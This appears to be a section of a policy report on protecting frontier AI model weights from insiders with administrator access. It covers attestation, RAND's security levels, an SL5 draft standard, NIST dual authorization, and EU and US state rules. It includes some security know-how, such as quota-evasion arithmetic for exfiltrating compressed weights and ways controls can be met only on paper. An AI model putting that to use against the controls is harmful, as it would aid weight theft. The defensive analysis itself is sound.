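Removing the shell makes some repairs slower. AWS acknowledges that its staff occasionally can't debug a subtle fault on a production server. They then work with the customer to reproduce it on separate Nitro hardware reserved for debugging, which holds no production data. AWS considers removing the shell worth this inconvenience and tries to compensate by testing more before each release.

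An AI company could do the same with made-up weights of the same size and shape as the real ones, since most hardware and network faults don't depend on the weights' values. Engineers could then have full root access to the machine running them without being able to steal the real weights.

This works well for a fault in one server but badly for a fault that depends on scale. To reproduce the slow data loading in SK Telecom's 60-node training job elsewhere, engineers would have needed a second cluster of up to 480 GPUs. Otherwise the operator would have had to erase the weights from the real cluster and stop training while they investigated. Better measurements, chosen in advance as Apple's are, would reduce the number of such cases, but nobody can predict every measurement that a future investigation will need.

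Automatic recovery also becomes more important. If a node stops responding, the operator can restart it, let it prove again that it is running approved software, and give it a new copy of the key.

### Use on AI clusters

The expanded PCC shows that this approach can work for large models on GPUs. Apple's new Siri uses a custom version of Google's Gemini and runs on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, according to *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026). *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) adds that Google and Apple jointly built the software for the host machines and opened its code for inspection. Google owns the machines, but only Apple approves PCC's software.

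Apple introduced the full set of protections gradually during a preview in summer 2026. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Apple still runs PCC on its own chips as well, and that the companies have not disclosed how much capacity the Google version has. Google's Private AI Compute applies similar restrictions to TPUs, Google's own AI chips.

These services all run finished models to answer requests (inference). They are designed to protect users' data, so they are only indirect evidence of how companies protect model weights. A company could follow every rule for user data and still keep an unprotected copy of the weights on the cluster that trained the model. There is little or no public evidence that a leading developer uses attestation to lock its own administrators out of its most advanced weights at any stage.

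Inference software is stable enough for careful review. If a company releases a new version twice a week, reviewers have to approve only about 100 measurements a year.

Training and research are much harder. Suppose 200 researchers each change their code ten times a day. If every change alters the measurement, the company has to approve 2,000 measurements a day, and no reviewer could study them properly. It could instead approve one general image that runs whatever code a researcher submits. The attestation would then be correct but nearly useless against a malicious researcher, who could submit a script that copies the weights.

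A large training run falls between these cases. Its main program changes less often than experimental code, so the company could lock most of it into an attested image and let researchers adjust only listed settings, such as the learning rate. Every node, including replacements for failed ones, would have to pass a check of the software it was running before it joined the run. The nodes would also need to encrypt the data they exchange and any checkpoints they save.

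On AWS, a developer can already train models on machines whose hosts have no operator login. The developer's own administrators usually keep root inside the virtual machines because they need it to fix unforeseen problems. The developer can reserve attested images for finished models and the most stable training jobs. For other work, it can rely on temporary access grants, a second person's approval and limits on outgoing data.

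## RAND's security levels and the rules for AI developers

AI developers mostly decide for themselves how tightly to limit the people who run their clusters, just as Amazon and Apple chose to remove administrator logins from some servers. Several organizations have published recommendations for developers, and the best-known come from RAND, a US research organization. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels that developers' policies and later standards have borrowed. No law requires a developer to reach any of these levels, and the laws that do bind developers are much vaguer about administrators.

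### Five levels for five kinds of attacker

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. They listed 38 ways to steal model weights and estimated which attackers could use each one. Each security level (SL) is defined by the strongest attacker it should stop, and includes all the measures of the levels below it. The table shows what each level adds for people with access to the weights.

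| Level | Attacker it should stop | Who can reach the weights | Approval | Logging | Insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Relevant groups of employees | No second person | Which account opened the weights, and when | Basic security training |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Staff who need access, including the whole relevant development team | No second person | Every sensitive action, in a log that nobody can edit | Not part of the threat model |
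| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | At most 100, 50 or 20 people, depending on the type of access | Two people for changes to sensitive code, and several for copying the weights | People check samples and software looks for anomalies | Background checks, then screening every six months |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | No outside companies | A wait of about 24 hours before changes to the weights' interface | Hardware prevents editing | Screening like that for US nuclear weapons staff |
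| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Only people on an isolated network, or users of special hardware | Nobody may work on the system alone | As in SL4 | Physical protection against threats and extortion |

SL3 matters most for administrators because it is the first level meant to stop insiders. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits the output. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. Nobody has persistent access, and security staff must review each sensitive action before it happens. RAND points out that measures against insiders also hinder outsiders who have taken over an employee's account or device.

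A company could formally meet those caps while 160 other people have root or cluster-admin access to machines from which they could copy the weights.

Output limits also need to be set carefully. RAND suggests that each researcher might receive a quota of one gigabyte a month, with at most 50 accounts. A thief with one account would need 83 years to remove a one-terabyte model. But RAND advises assuming that a thief will compress the weights to four bits each. If the one-terabyte model was stored at two bytes per weight, this would shrink it to 250 gigabytes, and someone who controlled all 50 accounts could take it in five months. RAND also suggests a far safer limit of 1% of the model's size per year for all users combined.

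The experts disagreed about both measures. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Some considered output limits extremely useful, while others said they would badly harm legitimate work. That concern is reasonable for public services. The hardware limit suggested for SL4 caps yearly output at 5% of the model's size, which for a one-terabyte model allows about 1,600 characters of text a second, shared among all users. Such a limit is much easier to accept on a research cluster with no outside customers.

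SL5 conflicts with the emergency access that Google keeps. RAND would allow no way to recover a lost key to the weights, and would bar staff from connecting an outside device to the isolated network, even to end an outage. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and expected it to require help from national security agencies.

### What SL5 would demand of administrators

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, is working to help companies reach the highest level, SL5. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group wants US developers to be able to activate SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), aims to make that possible by 2028 or 2029. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief were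 among the contributors, who did not necessarily endorse the result.

The draft puts the weights in "weight enclaves," small isolated networks inside a larger network that has no connection to the outside world. Suppose a GPU in an enclave fails and an administrator has to find out why. The draft would impose these conditions:

- Two authorized people must be in the room at all times. Only staff with the highest of five sensitivity levels may enter without an escort, so a vendor's engineer needs one, and the company logs everything the engineer does.
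- Nobody may bring in a wireless device.
- The administrator can't improvise a diagnostic script. The draft bans interactive coding environments from the enclaves, and all code needs testing and a cryptographic signature first.
- Any operation on the weights needs two people's authorization, and at least one of them must be a designated custodian of the weights.
- Root on the host must not expose the weights. The GPU itself has to block the host from its memory, and the host must be unable to override this "even with privileged access."

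Current chips do not fully meet the last condition. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on protections in the server's main processor to isolate their memory. The researchers therefore urge developers to negotiate with chip makers years in advance.

The other conditions would work well against a hijacked account, because an attacker in another country can't enter the room. They would also slow repairs. A fault like the one that delayed data loading on SK Telecom's cluster could take far longer to trace if every new test needed review and a signature.

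The draft relies heavily on vetting to guard against malicious administrators. Custodians would fill in a form modeled on the one for US security clearances, have their references interviewed, and be screened again every 13 months. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to resist a capable state, and think dual authorization partly compensates for this. They also leave open whether self-certification is good enough, since the company's own security chief would accredit its secure rooms.

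This first version focuses on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so it barely covers everyday matters such as how long a grant of access should last. The group is now building mock SL5 data centers with leading developers, according to MATS, a research training program. There is no public evidence that any developer runs real work at SL5.

RAND has extended its levels to research know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (RAND, 2026) points out that someone can pass on a valuable technique in a short conversation. Limits on root access do much less to protect that kind of secret.

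### NIST's dual-authorization control

The draft's two-person rule builds on an older control in SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of security controls for information systems. Control AC-3(2) requires dual authorization, meaning that two authorized people must approve a privileged command or other action before it is carried out. The organization selects which commands and actions need this approval. NIST advises rotating the duty to make collusion harder, and considering the danger of delay where safety depends on a quick response.

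This control resembles Google's approval of individual commands more than Anthropic's approval of access for a period. Its weakness is that the organization writes the list of operations that need two people, so a company could require two people to delete a backup, let one person copy the weights, and still say it had implemented the control. The SL5 draft narrows that choice by focusing on operations on the weights and on the keys that protect them.

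US federal agencies must follow SP 800-53, whose current revision dates from September 2020, and cloud services sold to them must meet requirements based on it. Contractors and private companies often align their practices with NIST's standards, as Biometric Update notes, but an AI developer has no general duty to do so. Even agencies may not have to use AC-3(2), because NIST leaves it out of its standard sets of controls, including the set for high-impact systems.

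Dual authorization also does little to control a supplier's staff if the supplier runs the approval system. The Australian Signals Directorate's *ISM* (2026), a government manual, added two recommendations in September that address this problem more directly. An organization should let a service provider connect only with approved tools, from approved addresses and during approved times. It should also keep its own log of the provider's access, which the provider can't modify or delete. A BeyondTrust customer with such a log would still have had evidence after intruders erased the records on the product.

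### Duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk," meaning the most advanced ones, to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The rules took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

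A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the law. Meta refused to sign, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Under the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), each developer specifies which attackers its security should stop, and these must include insiders. Developers must prevent staff from copying weights to unmanaged devices and limit physical access to "required personnel only," according to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. They must also run background checks on employees and contractors who could access the weights.

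The chapter's rules on access to unreleased weights come closest to regulating administrators. A developer should authorize only the people and software that need this access, require multi-factor login, and audit the permissions at least every six months. It should also limit how many people can reach the weights without going through a hardened interface. These duties cover an administrator with root access, although the chapter doesn't single out privileged accounts. It sets no maximum number of people and doesn't require a second person's approval.

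An earlier draft of the EU's GPAI Code of Practice named RAND's SL3 as the minimum security level. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared that draft with what companies had already promised. The final code dropped the reference to SL3, which left developers more freedom and gave regulators less to measure them against.

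### State laws and the White House Accord

No general US federal law sets security standards for model weights. Three states require large developers to publish safety frameworks, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). The table adds details from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) and *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026).

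| Measure | Whom it covers | Start | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | January 2026 | Publish a framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | January 1, 2027 | Publish a framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
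| Illinois' SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, voluntarily | Signed September 29, 2026 | Form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026 |

California's law requires a developer to describe how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders. It doesn't mention privileged access or a second person's approval, and it sets no minimum level of protection. A developer that let 500 people copy its weights could comply by publishing an accurate description of its weak controls, though few developers would want to disclose them.

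SB 53's incident reporting rule also has a gap. Theft of weights is reportable only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer might not have to tell the state if an administrator copied a model and sold it.

The White House Accord could go further, because it includes a promise of minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. It isn't yet public whether those standards will cover administrators. If they don't, the auditors could approve a company's safety procedures without checking who has root access.

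### What developers say and what outsiders can check

AI developers mostly publish security goals. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the nonprofit model evaluator METR, covers 12 companies' policies and identifies the security of model weights as a common element. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends a RAND level for each dangerous capability, but it is not a claim that the company has reached those levels. Anthropic says its ASL-3 protections are in place, but unlike RAND's SL3, they don't cover threats from employees who can request access to the weights.

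An outside analysis from 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts leading companies at roughly SL3. In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, a leader of the SL5 Task Force said that researchers' laptops still sometimes held model weights. This would fail even SL2, which allows weights only on servers. Companies may have fixed it since, but outsiders can't confirm it because no leading developer publishes who can reach its weights or how often approvers refuse a request.

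An auditor allowed inside could settle much of the question with a few tests:

1. List every account that could read a copy of the weights, including through root or cluster-admin, and compare the total with RAND's caps.
2. Ask an engineer to change security code without a second approval, using any override that the system offers.
3. Check whether last month's temporary permissions have really expired.
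4. Take an ordinary administrator's credentials and try to copy a dummy model out of the cluster.

RAND's benchmark for SL3 includes a test in which a hired attack team gets employee credentials. Auditors found unlocked racks at the NSA by checking them directly.

Regulators don't yet do this routinely. The European Commission can now request information and access to a model, but that access doesn't show who administers the cluster. A later RAND report on nuclear, chemical and health care security concluded that requirements need both verification and enforcement to work. California's law provides for penalties but no regular inspection. Illinois will require audits starting in 2028.

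### Should rules prescribe the controls?

Supporters of detailed rules argue that vague ones let each company decide how much security is enough. RAND accepts this where a breach would mainly hurt the company itself, but considers it a problem when the public shares the risk. Precise rules are also easier to enforce, because an auditor can check whether more than 20 people are able to copy the weights, while the meaning of "adequate" security could be disputed for years.

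Opponents reply that detailed rules soon go out of date. RAND's suggested password rules for SL2, for example, include changing passwords every several months, with a reference to NIST guidelines that had already advised against routine changes. A company that treated the list as law would have had to follow the worse practice. A rule that every administrator session must go through a recorded bastion would also make little sense for AWS's Nitro hosts, which have no administrator sessions to record.

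Organizations can also comply with detailed rules on paper without improving their security. A developer can satisfy a two-person rule with an approver who agrees to everything. The NSA reported that it had reduced its number of privileged users, but couldn't support this with a reliable count. RAND warns that a fixed list may draw attention away from an organization's particular weaknesses, and presents its own levels as a guide for security teams, not a standard.

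As a compromise, governments could add detail in stages. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies first tell the government how they protect their weights, and that the rules become stricter as models grow more capable. US states are roughly at the first stage. The later stages may come too late, since some SL5 measures depend on buildings and chips that take years to produce.

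Another option is to prescribe the result and leave the design to the company. A rule could state that no single person may be able to copy the weights, and require an outside team to attempt it every year with a real administrator's credentials. The company could then choose among approval of each command, a safe proxy and servers with no login. The EU's code already lets developers substitute other measures that achieve the same objective, but it lacks such a clear test. The test would expose many weak controls that look sound on paper. Passing it would still show only that one team failed in the time it had, and a foreign intelligence service may have better tools and several years.
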